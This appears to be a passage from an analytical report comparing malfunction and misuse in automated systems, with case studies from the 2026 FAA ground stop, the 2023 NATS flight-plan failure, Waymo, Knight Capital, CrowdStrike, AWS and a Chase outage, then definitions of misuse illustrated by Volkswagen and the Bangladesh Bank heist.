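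Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* notes that nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when departures stopped. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and every aircraft landed safely. Tracing the flood took hours. L3Harris then blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites, which steadied the network. As a precaution, the FAA had the broadcasting function turned off on about 60 similar devices. Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. Travel Noire (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, with over 1.5 million passengers affected.

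### What failed at El Dorado

HPE said its devices "did not fail". In *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’* (Burke, 2026), its chief executive said the product was a bridge between old circuits and newer networks, not a router, and that it had operated as L3Harris configured it. The configuration included multicasting, which sends the same message to many recipients at once and which Neri said this job did not require. The Straits Times' *US aviation authority pauses installation of gear tied to messy flight halt* reports that the setting normally produces repeated connection requests.

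If the device's settings count as its specification, HPE is probably right. But Bedford said on 17 November that the FAA thought it had disabled multicasting, and that he had seen no sign that the installation had changed the setting. He could not yet explain how multicasting had become active. As with the mistyped crossing time, a machine apparently followed its settings and did something its operators did not want.

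L3Harris (2026) disputed that its configuration was to blame. Its statement of 30 November attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. If so, each type might work properly by itself. But Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the Cisco and Juniper equipment can work together, and Cisco said the same in its own analysis, provided that the installer integrates them properly. The analysis appears in *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Cisco argued that devices with the broadcasting feature turned on belong nearer the centre of the network, that L3Harris had put them at the edge, and that it had then been slow to detect the instability.

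Cisco has an interest in the answer, since its routers were the ones that could not cope. L3Harris asked for a software change after the incident, and according to the Journal's sources it asked Cisco. HPE says it received no such request. The request suggests that L3Harris sees a weakness in the old routers, but it does not show that they failed to meet any specification they had in 2001.

Duffy and Bedford both described a bad installation, but Bedford also saw a flaw in the network itself. Duffy told a Senate panel on 2 December that the equipment was not defective and blamed its configuration, its place in the network and inadequate monitoring. "This was our vendor's error," he said, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. A day earlier, Bedford had said that the bad installation and configuration exposed a "design flaw" in the network that neither the FAA nor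 L3Harris had noticed until three elements coincided, as Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies*. Those elements were most likely the multicast setting, the damaged fibre line and the old routers.

Procedure also contributed. Duffy's department allowed the work on a busy Friday afternoon because it expected work at such a remote site to have little or no effect on the wider airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026), reported that such jobs used to involve at least six FAA employees. Now one liaison often coordinates the work but does not approve it, and the agency has dropped a review in which local staff considered what could go wrong. These claims come from unnamed sources and from a union with an interest in FAA staffing, though Duffy accepted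 that the agency should supervise its contractors more closely.

The flood probably would not have happened without multicasting. The FAA turned the function off elsewhere as a precaution, and CNN's source said investigators had recreated the problem in a laboratory and traced it to an overlooked setting. A sound fibre line would probably have prevented the flood too, because the installation might then have gone normally. But fibre lines will sometimes be faulty, and technicians will sometimes choose the wrong setting. The network was already vulnerable before anyone arrived in El Dorado, because one device at a remote radio site could disturb 17 control centres.

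Installing the device could be risky even though, as officials have often pointed out, 68 earlier installations caused no problems. If each installation had a one-in-fifty chance of starting a flood, independently of the others, there would still be about a 25% chance (0.98^68) that all 68 would go well. L3Harris told lawmakers that it had installed 400 of the devices but that only 69 were in operation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The full programme is expected to include more than 3,600, which would mean about 72 floods at a rate of one per fifty installations.

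The network malfunctioned, because its task was to carry radio and radar signals reliably, including during routine maintenance, and for several hours it did not. HPE's device within it may well have worked correctly. The most direct fault was in the configuration. The network's design let the resulting error spread, and the procedure allowed the work to begin on a busy afternoon without a careful look at what might go wrong. Nobody has reported evidence of an attack.

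This judgement is provisional, because the FAA was still evaluating its preliminary analysis when Bedford testified. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and audit the FAA's oversight of it. Duffy said L3Harris had not handed over its logs from the day of the failure. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. The FAA has suspended further installations and is searching the rest of the network for similar flaws.

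The FAA has searched for such flaws before. In November 2009, a technician from L3Harris's predecessor misconfigured a router in Los Angeles, which delayed or grounded hundreds of flights. In response, the FAA introduced procedures to make network changes safer. Bedford told the committee that he did not think the procedures had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

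### The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

Britain's air traffic control failure on 28 August 2023 began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, not with an installation or a damaged line. An airline had filed the plan, and IFPS, the European processing system, had accepted it. At 8.32 that morning it reached FPRSA-R, the NATS system that converts flight plans for the older computer at Swanwick. The route included navigation points at Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in Normandy, which both have the code DVL.

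FPRSA-R receives each plan in two forms, the route as the airline filed it and a longer list of points that IFPS derives from it. It then extracts the British part of the route. According to a NATS report the following week, the software used the longer list to work out correctly where the flight would enter and leave British airspace, then searched the filed route for the same points.

The software found the entry point but not the exit point. The rules do not require an airline to name its exit point, so the software moved on to later points on the longer list, looking for one that was also in the filed route. It reached DVL, the code for Deauville, and found a match, but the DVL in the filed route was the one in North Dakota. This put the aircraft's exit from British airspace thousands of miles before its entry, and the software could not extract a route between the two points.

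The designers had set the program to stop, as a last resort, when it could not resolve a situation, so that no controller would receive wrong data. It stopped, and the backup took over on separate hardware, applied the same software to the same plan and stopped too. All this took less than 20 seconds.

The repair took much longer. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the on-call engineer could not get into the system remotely and had to travel to the site. NATS did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure, by which time the stored flight data was running out. The converter was working again by about 2.30 p.m., and NATS lifted the last traffic restrictions just after 6 p.m. More than 700,000 passengers had their flights cancelled or delayed.

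FPRSA-R seems to have run every instruction as its programmers wrote it. If the specification required the program to stop whenever it could not resolve a plan, it also met its specification. But NATS had installed the converter to process valid flight plans and the backup to keep the service going, and on 28 August both failed to do so. This was a malfunction, caused by a rule that matched points by name without checking that they were in the right order or the right part of the world. The failure also supports Floridi, Fresco and Primiero's argument that a copy of a program cannot fall short of its design. The backup failed because it shared the converter's faulty design.

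The program could have protected controllers from the bad route without stopping every other flight plan. It could have set that one plan aside for a person to look at, as IFPS does with plans it cannot process. NATS could fairly defend the shutdown as safe, since a false route on a controller's screen might have put aircraft in danger. But it accepted that removing the single message would have been a better response, and began changing the software to do that.

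The converter had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 before this one stopped it. At about three million plans a year, a one-in-15-million combination would occur roughly every five years. This record is far stronger evidence than 68 trouble-free installations in the United States, but it shows only that the fault was rarely triggered. Engineers would have learned more about whether the software could handle duplicate names from a single test with two points called DVL.

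### Waymo's cars in a closed stretch of freeway

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after several of them drove into a construction closure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

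The cars could steer, brake and follow a road, but they misjudged where they were allowed to go. Nothing made public points to a broken sensor or computer, so the case doesn't easily fit the older idea that a malfunction means something broke. The car industry has separate standards for these two kinds of problem.

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2011 and revised in 2018, defines malfunctioning behaviour in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems as a failure or as behaviour that the design did not intend. Engineers first list hazards, such as brakes that come on by themselves at speed, then rate how badly each could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid that harm. The ratings produce a level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. For random hardware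 faults at level D, the usual target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous although nothing in them has broken. The designers may have left a situation out of the specification, or the sensors and software may not be good enough to handle it. The standard calls both functional insufficiencies, and calls the circumstances that expose them triggering conditions. A camera might work perfectly while the software follows painted lane lines past a row of cones, because the designers never considered a closure in which the old lines were still visible. Engineers use simulation, track tests and driving on real roads to try to find such situations before the public does. They then improve the system or restrict where it may operate.

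ISO 21448 also requires engineers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but this mostly means a driver who misunderstands the system or trusts it too much, without intending harm. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. The industry therefore has separate standards for faults, insufficient performance and attacks, and a manufacturer may have a different team working on each.

Based on public information, the freeway incidents belong under ISO 21448. They are also malfunctions by the definition based on intention, even though nothing broke. Waymo gave its cars the task of driving on freeways, where construction closures are common, and plainly did not intend them to drive through one. The narrower sense in ISO 26262 is useful to engineers because they can find and replace a broken part, whereas insufficient judgement requires better software or a smaller area of operation,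 but the danger to a construction worker behind the cones is the same in either case.

The boundary between the standards is also less clear for software that learns. If Waymo's training data had contained too few closures of this kind, engineers might disagree about whether the gap was a mistake in development, which ISO 26262 would cover, or a limit of the technology. Avizienis and colleagues would probably call it a development fault either way.

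The same Fortune article reports a much more favourable figure from Waymo, which analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If those drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 194. The analysis is the company's own and depends on a fair human comparison. But modest mistakes in that comparison would not reverse the result, because the distance is large and the difference is wide.

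Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, so they would hardly have changed that figure even if they had fallen within the period. A count of injury crashes leaves out near misses, and an average over all driving mostly reflects the conditions the cars meet most often. Cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle one uncommon situation badly. California's decision to take the cars off the freeways but leave them on city streets was consistent with both findings. On 18 November they were still giving more than half a million rides a week on those streets. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and did not yet have a fix for one of them.

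## Malfunctions in trading, payments and online services

The failures in air and road traffic mostly came from ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong setting or a code that two navigation points share. People who work on paper make similar mistakes, but a clerk who misreads an instruction usually sends out only one wrong order. Automation can make the same mistake far more harmful because it acts quickly and copies the mistake, and because people depend on it.

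Suppose a pricing mistake adds £1 to every sale. A shop till that handles 60 sales an hour overcharges customers by £60 before the manager notices an hour later. An online checkout that handles 60 sales a second overcharges them by £216,000 in the same hour. Copying the software can also multiply the loss. If a chain uses the same till software in 500 shops, its customers lose £30,000 in that hour. The damage from dependence is harder to calculate. If the chain's delivery vans get their instructions from the tills, a till failure stops the vans too, although nothing is wrong with them.

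### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a program that sent its orders to the exchanges ran out of control and cost the firm more than $460 million. The American market regulator, the SEC, describes the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

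The program, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. An old feature of SMARS, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of SMARS, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

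In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace an old feature called Power Peg and reused that feature's flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the last of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

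The exchange's programme opened on 1 August. If a customer wants 500 shares and the server sends orders for 100 at a time, it should count the trades and stop after five, but without a working counter it continues until someone stops it. Knight's software kept trading in this way on 212 orders from small investors, making more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but SMARS did not receive that information.

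Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions produced the loss, which averaged about $10.2 million for each minute of trading, though the final sum depended on later prices.

Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly trace where the positions had come from.

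The technology team then tried to find the problem while the system kept trading. Perhaps because the new code was the most recent change, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Removing it reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, and more orders went wrong.

This case supports the claim that machines act too fast for people to check them, since nobody can review 1,500 trades a second. The SEC concluded that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The case is weaker evidence that people cannot stop a machine in time, because 45 minutes is long enough to disconnect a server. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and each minute staff spent on diagnosis cost about as much as a small company might earn in a year.

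An automatic limit would have helped much more than a quicker employee. The account that collected the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, enough to pass that limit in less than a second. A $2 million limit might have stopped trading too often, because the account also held routine mismatches, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost about 7% of the position, the same proportion as it actually did, the mistake would have cost it roughly $7 million.

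In October 2011, ten months before Knight's August 2012 failure, one of the firm's trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not broadly review whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the August 2012 failure, less than 3% of what Knight had lost in it. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the market.

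### One file on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the security software that companies use to detect attacks on their computers. The update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

The software, which CrowdStrike calls a sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor everything other programs do, and it starts early enough to catch an attacker's program as the computer boots. But a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer, instead of closing a single program as an error in a word processor usually does.

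CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor after long testing, and between releases it sends small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor and one of these files. A version of the sensor released in February 2024 introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

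This did no harm for five months because every file of that type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never needed to read a 21st one. On 19 July, a new file required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read the 21st value, read past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested this type of pattern several times. Its 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard, a stress test passed, and the first few files had worked on customers' machines. A separate program, the Content Validator, also checked each new file before release, but it used a written definition that called for 21 values, while the sensor supplied only 20. The new file therefore passed the check, even though the mismatch caused it to crash the computers that received it.

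CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Computers that had already crashed often loaded the file again when they restarted, and crashed before they could download a corrected one. A technician frequently had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If each of the 8.5 million machines had needed 15 minutes of someone's time, the repairs would have taken more than two million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 people.

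According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were online by the afternoon of 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal week-to-week variation. These percentages slightly overstate the recovery because they include computers that never crashed. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion. That figure is a modelled estimate of other companies' losses and is much less certain than the SEC's figure for Knight.

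A hospital with 200 computers can easily cope if one breaks, because staff can use another. But if all 200 run the same sensor and receive the same faulty file, the spare computers crash with the rest. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. Anyone who had assumed that the computers would fail independently would have thought it practically impossible for all 200 to crash on the same day.

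#### Why a staged release would have helped

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines and checks for problems before sending it to a larger group. CrowdStrike did not do this with its pattern files. Suppose it had first sent the new file to 85,000 machines, 1% of those that eventually crashed, and waited an hour. Many would have gone offline almost at once, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of the relevant kind of activity. CrowdStrike could then have withdrawn the file while the other 8.4 million machines were still working. If the first group had been CrowdStrike's own test computers, perhaps no customer would have noticed.

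CrowdStrike has since introduced releases of this kind. Each file must now pass a trial on a small group before going to successively larger ones, with a pause after each step to study the effects. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files. The pauses delay the newest protection, which is one reason security companies like to send such files quickly.

A staged release catches a fault only if the fault appears during the pause between stages. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this did not expose the fault because no order carried the reused flag until 1 August. A staged release might also have missed the fault in the British flight-plan converter, which stayed hidden for years. The CrowdStrike fault was unusually easy to catch because it crashed machines immediately and in the same way everywhere.

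### An empty address at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that began with a single empty record in the Domain Name System (DNS). Computers use DNS to turn a name into another machine's numerical address. The empty record was for DynamoDB, a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses for many of its own services in Northern Virginia.

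AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this happened. DynamoDB runs on a large and changing collection of machines, so AWS uses software to keep the directory up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations, and each puts new plans into effect, so that the work continues if one fails.

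One Enactor picked up a plan, labelled plan 100 here, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and began applying it to one address after another. It ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner kept writing plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied a later one, plan 110, to every address. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At about the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced plan 110 with plan 100, relying on its earlier check, which was now badly out of date. The clean-up then deleted plan 100 as obsolete, although the main address was now using it, and left that address pointing to no machines.

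Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. Neither Enactor would have caused the problem on its own. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so a person had to repair the records.

The failure began at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time, which was early morning in Europe. AWS's engineers started work immediately and found the cause in 50 minutes. They first had to repair some of their own tools, which the outage had also affected. By 2.25 a.m. they had restored the directory, and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes.

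The whole outage lasted until 2.20 p.m., so the original fault accounts for only about a fifth of its length. The rest came from services that relied on DynamoDB. EC2, which rents out virtual computers, keeps a kind of lease on each physical server and will not start a new virtual computer on a server without one. A program uses DynamoDB to renew the leases every few minutes. Many leases ran out during the night, and when the database returned, the program tried to renew them all at once. This took so long that requests expired before the program could finish them, and more requests joined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4.14 a.m., after several other attempts, engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and by 5.28 a.m. every server had a lease.

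New virtual computers could then start, but a backlog in another system left many of them without a network connection. When these machines failed automatic health checks, the software took them out of service, put them back when the next check succeeded, and then took them out again. The checks became overloaded, and the software began to remove working capacity from whole data centres. At 9.36 a.m. engineers switched off this automatic removal, which had been designed for machines that break one at a time, and the healthy machines returned to service.

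Customers could do much less than the engineers. Virtual computers that were already running kept working, and companies with a copy of their database in another region could use it, though it might be out of date. Most others had to wait. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), the messaging service Signal and some of Amazon's own streaming services were down for hours. Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence. Customers could not open a support request until 2.40 a.m. AWS's spare support centre in another region had taken over as planned, but a faulty reply from an accounts system then locked out legitimate users.

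InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage revived arguments about whether companies should spread their services over several regions or leave the public cloud. Using several regions would have helped many customers that night, but it costs more because a company has to run and synchronise a second copy all year to cover a few hours of failure. It also protects a company only from dependencies it knows about. For example, some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift in every region consult a login service in Virginia.

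AWS published no figure for its customers' losses. CyberCube, which models such losses for insurers, estimated the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. The width of that range suggests how hard it is to count losses from an outage when so many businesses use AWS indirectly. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

### The Chase bug and everybody else's payments

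On 16 November 2026, a software bug slowed transactions for most of the working day at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, with more than 86 million customers. It also delayed payments at other banks. According to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*, Chase said the bug was in "on-premise hardware systems", meaning computers on its own premises, and that nothing suggested an attack.

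Much less is known about this case than about the other three, because Chase has not published a technical account. According to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, the most specific explanation comes from an FBI official, who traced the trouble to a software release that Chase had rolled out to some of its systems that morning. Some experts suspected a hurried security patch, since companies were fixing unusually many newly discovered flaws that month, but nobody has said publicly that this release was a patch. In WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that the public had received only "dribs and drabs" about the month's outages.

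Customers began noticing the outage at about 9 a.m. Eastern time. Chase said throughout that they still had access to their accounts and funds, which was probably true for many but plainly wrong for some. Customers in Dallas told CBS News that they could not make deposits or payments (*Bank outage disrupts customer access to accounts and services nationwide*). One man withdrew cash and saw no change in his balance. A Colorado family tried two drive-up cash machines without success, although a machine inside one of the branches worked later (Denver7, *Chase identifies cause of banking outage as Colorado customers report ATM problems*).

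A payment between two banks needs both of them to respond. Steve Beaty, a computer scientist at MSU Denver, told Denver7 that when an end point is slow, "everything behind it queues up". Suppose other banks send Chase 100 payments a second and it can normally handle 120. If a bug reduces that to 80, the queue grows by 20 a second and reaches 72,000 after an hour. Once Chase fixes the bug, the queue shrinks by only 20 a second, so it takes another hour to clear. The sending bank's customers see a delay even if its own computers are working normally.

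U.S. Bank said its systems were not directly affected but warned of delays on Zelle, a network for sending money between customers of different banks. Bank of America said its systems ran normally all day, and Zelle's operator said the same of the network. The evidence is less clear for Wells Fargo. NDTV Profit's *First Flights, Now Big US Banks* reports that the bank posted a notice saying online banking was "temporarily unavailable" and directed customers to cash machines, branches and the telephone. Slow transactions at Chase do not obviously explain why Wells Fargo's online banking would be unavailable.

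Chase insisted that this was "not a systemic issue". It had a point, since the bug does not seem to have spread to any other bank's software, and payments that did not involve Chase could go ahead. But if a fifth of another bank's transfers go to or from Chase customers, a slowdown at Chase can delay a fifth of its transfers, and its staff can only explain the delay. The Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, phoned banks within minutes to check that the problem was contained, according to a source in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). The head of the OCC later called the outage isolated, and the agency planned to examine it more closely.

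Chase said transactions were posting normally by about 6.30 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages*, so the disruption lasted about nine and a half hours. Nobody has worked out what it cost. Counts of early-afternoon complaints on Downdetector, a website where users report problems, ranged from nearly 4,700 to more than 20,000, depending on the source. Even the higher figure is about one in 4,300 of Chase's customers, but most people with a failed payment do not report it to a website, and some of those who do may blame the wrong bank.

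Some of the cost fell on customers as fees. Amure (2026), in *'It is not cyber-related'*, found that Chase had announced no automatic refunds. Federal guidance advises customers to ask for a refund but does not require the bank to give one. Chase charges $34 for an overdraft, up to three times a day. If one in a thousand of its 78 million active digital customers had paid a single fee because of the outage, they would have lost about $2.7 million in total. A bank is legally liable if it fails to carry out a proper transfer on time, but it has a defence if the customer knew of a technical malfunction when trying to pay. A warning banner in the app may therefore weaken customers' claims, though it may also help them plan their day.

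### Who could stop the harm, and who paid for it

All four were malfunctions under the definition based on intention, because each system failed at a task its operators had given it and nobody meant it to fail. Knight, CrowdStrike and, if the FBI official is right, Chase had just changed their software. AWS had not, as far as its report shows. An unlucky delay during routine work exposed its fault, and a ban on new releases that week would not have prevented the failure.

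Knight, CrowdStrike and AWS all had checks in place, but the checks missed the faults. Knight's controls examined orders before they reached SMARS, and the fault was inside SMARS. CrowdStrike compared the file with a definition that did not match the program. AWS's software compared two plans at the right place but too early. More checks of the same kind would also have missed the faults. Counting the orders that left SMARS would probably have caught Knight's, and testing the file on one real computer would probably have caught CrowdStrike's.

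Stopping the system would have had very different effects in these cases. At Knight, the unwanted trades would have ended the moment someone disconnected SMARS, so an automatic stop could have saved nearly all the money. CrowdStrike stopped its update fairly quickly, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed. For AWS, the difficult part was restarting, because thousands of machines needed the same services as soon as these returned. The other banks could not stop the faulty system on 16 November because it belonged to Chase.

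The cases also differed in who was harmed. Knight bore most of its own loss, though its trades moved the prices of dozens of shares and some other investors overpaid. The firm merged with a competitor less than a year later. In the other three cases, much of the harm fell on customers, and on people such as Signal's users who had no contract with the company at fault. A company has less reason to pay for second checks and slower releases when much of the harm falls on others, unless its customers, the courts or a regulator can make it pay for that harm.

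## What misuse is, tested on attacks and on abuse by owners

In a case of misuse, somebody wants the harm, or wants something that depends on it. This excludes the failures at Knight, CrowdStrike, AWS and Chase, because nobody there wanted the harm their software caused. But the word "misuse" has other established meanings, and two people counting cases will get very different totals if only one includes honest mistakes.

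### Over-reliance, foreseeable misuse and deliberate harm

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often use "misuse" to mean trusting a machine too much. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out this meaning in *Humans and Automation* (1997) and called the opposite mistake "disuse", as when staff switch off an alarm because it has often been wrong. They used "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who will work with the machine, and none of the three requires a wish to do harm.

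The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 because its officers relied too much on a display. The cable to the satellite antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, and the navigation system had switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The officers did not notice for about 34 hours, by which time the ship was some 17 miles off course. Their over-reliance was misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but the officers, like their passengers, wanted the ship to reach Boston. By the definition based on intention, the navigation system malfunctioned, and over-reliance made the result worse.

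The European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that does not fit an AI system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Suppose a company sells software that scores applicants for small personal loans, and a lender uses the scores to decide on mortgages. The lender has misused the product, perhaps in good faith, but the seller could have foreseen this. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess such misuse in advance and reduce the risk, for instance by changing the design or writing clearer instructions.

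Writers can switch between these meanings within a single document. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) cites the phrase about foreseeable misuse from the Act's 2021 draft, but also counts cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as misuse. A comparison of misuse with malfunction has to limit misuse to deliberate harm, because if misuse included over-reliance, the Royal Majesty grounding would count as both.

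### Outsiders, insiders and owners

Outsiders, insiders and owners can all misuse a system such as a city's traffic lights. An outsider with a grudge might open the cabinet and rewire the lamps. An insider uses genuine access against the operator's wishes, as two Los Angeles traffic engineers did in August 2006, when they disabled the signals at four busy junctions during a labour dispute. The city took four days to restore the system fully, and both men later pleaded guilty. A city that owns its signals decides what they are for, but it would still be misusing them if it secretly shortened the amber phase to collect more fines, even though nobody had broken in and every lamp followed the timing plan.

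Outsiders and insiders usually do harm by attacking a system, which means breaking into, deceiving or disrupting it against its operator's will. An attacker does not always need to break in. Navinder Sarao used an ordinary trading account to manipulate a futures market with deceptive orders.

A system that checks only the password will treat an outsider who has an employee's password as an insider. After attackers struck the British retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in 2025, investigators concentrated on groups known for tricking staff into giving them access, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*.

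An operator under attack wants to find the harm and stop it. But when the owner is causing the harm, the people who watch the system work for the owner, so a customer, a competitor, a whistle-blower or a regulator usually has to raise the alarm. That can take years. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in about 11 million diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully limited pollution only during them. The first of these cars had gone on sale around 2008, and outside researchers with portable equipment helped to expose the software. Volkswagen no longer owned the cars it had sold, so "owner" has to include a maker that still decides what the software does.

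Common definitions of AI safety and security leave out abuse by a system's owner. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) separate the two by intent: a safe AI system avoids unintended harm, and a secure one withstands deliberate attacks, including those by malicious insiders. But an owner who deliberately uses a working system to harm customers has neither caused unintended harm nor attacked the system, so a company could meet both definitions and still do a great deal of damage.

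### Recklessness and knowing neglect

A test based on intent is awkward to apply because intent has degrees. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, has four levels of fault. A person may cause harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently.

Suppose a bank manager releases an update that blocks 1,000 customers' payments. The customers are equally badly off whatever his state of mind. He acted purposely if he wanted the payments to fail, and knowingly if he only wanted to meet a deadline but knew they would fail. He was reckless if he knew of a serious risk and released the update without testing it, and negligent if he didn't think of the risk but should have.

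A failure is misuse if the manager wanted it and a malfunction if he never thought of it. For cases in between, it helps to ask whether the person's plan would still have worked if no harm had followed. A manager in a hurry would have been happy for every payment to go through, so the failure was a malfunction even if he was reckless. A thief commits misuse because his plan works only if somebody loses money.

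This test is lenient towards the manager who knew that the payments would fail. Courts often treat harm as intentional if the person knew it was practically certain, and a regulator might reasonably punish the manager more severely than a petty thief. Knowing whether an event was a malfunction or misuse therefore does little to establish how much blame anyone deserves.

Knowing neglect is even harder to judge, because it can last for years and many people share in it. Richard Horne heads the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government body that advises on computer security. He said at the launch of its annual review in November 2026 that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. He added that leaders might one day have to explain that they had seen the warning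 signs, understood the risks and still chosen wrongly, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

Routers that the FAA should have replaced in 2006 caused the American ground stop. The FAA neglected them, but no attacker was involved, and the people who kept them in service would have been glad if nothing had gone wrong, so the failure was a malfunction. If an attacker exploits neglected equipment, the attack is misuse and the neglect is one of its causes.

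### Forged orders from Bangladesh Bank

On 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account. The orders totalled about $951 million and were sent over SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions.

According to a Reuters investigation that July, the New York Fed at first rejected the orders because they lacked required details. The thieves added the details and resent the orders, and the Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million. Of this, $81 million went to accounts in false names at a bank branch in Manila and $20 million went to Sri Lanka.

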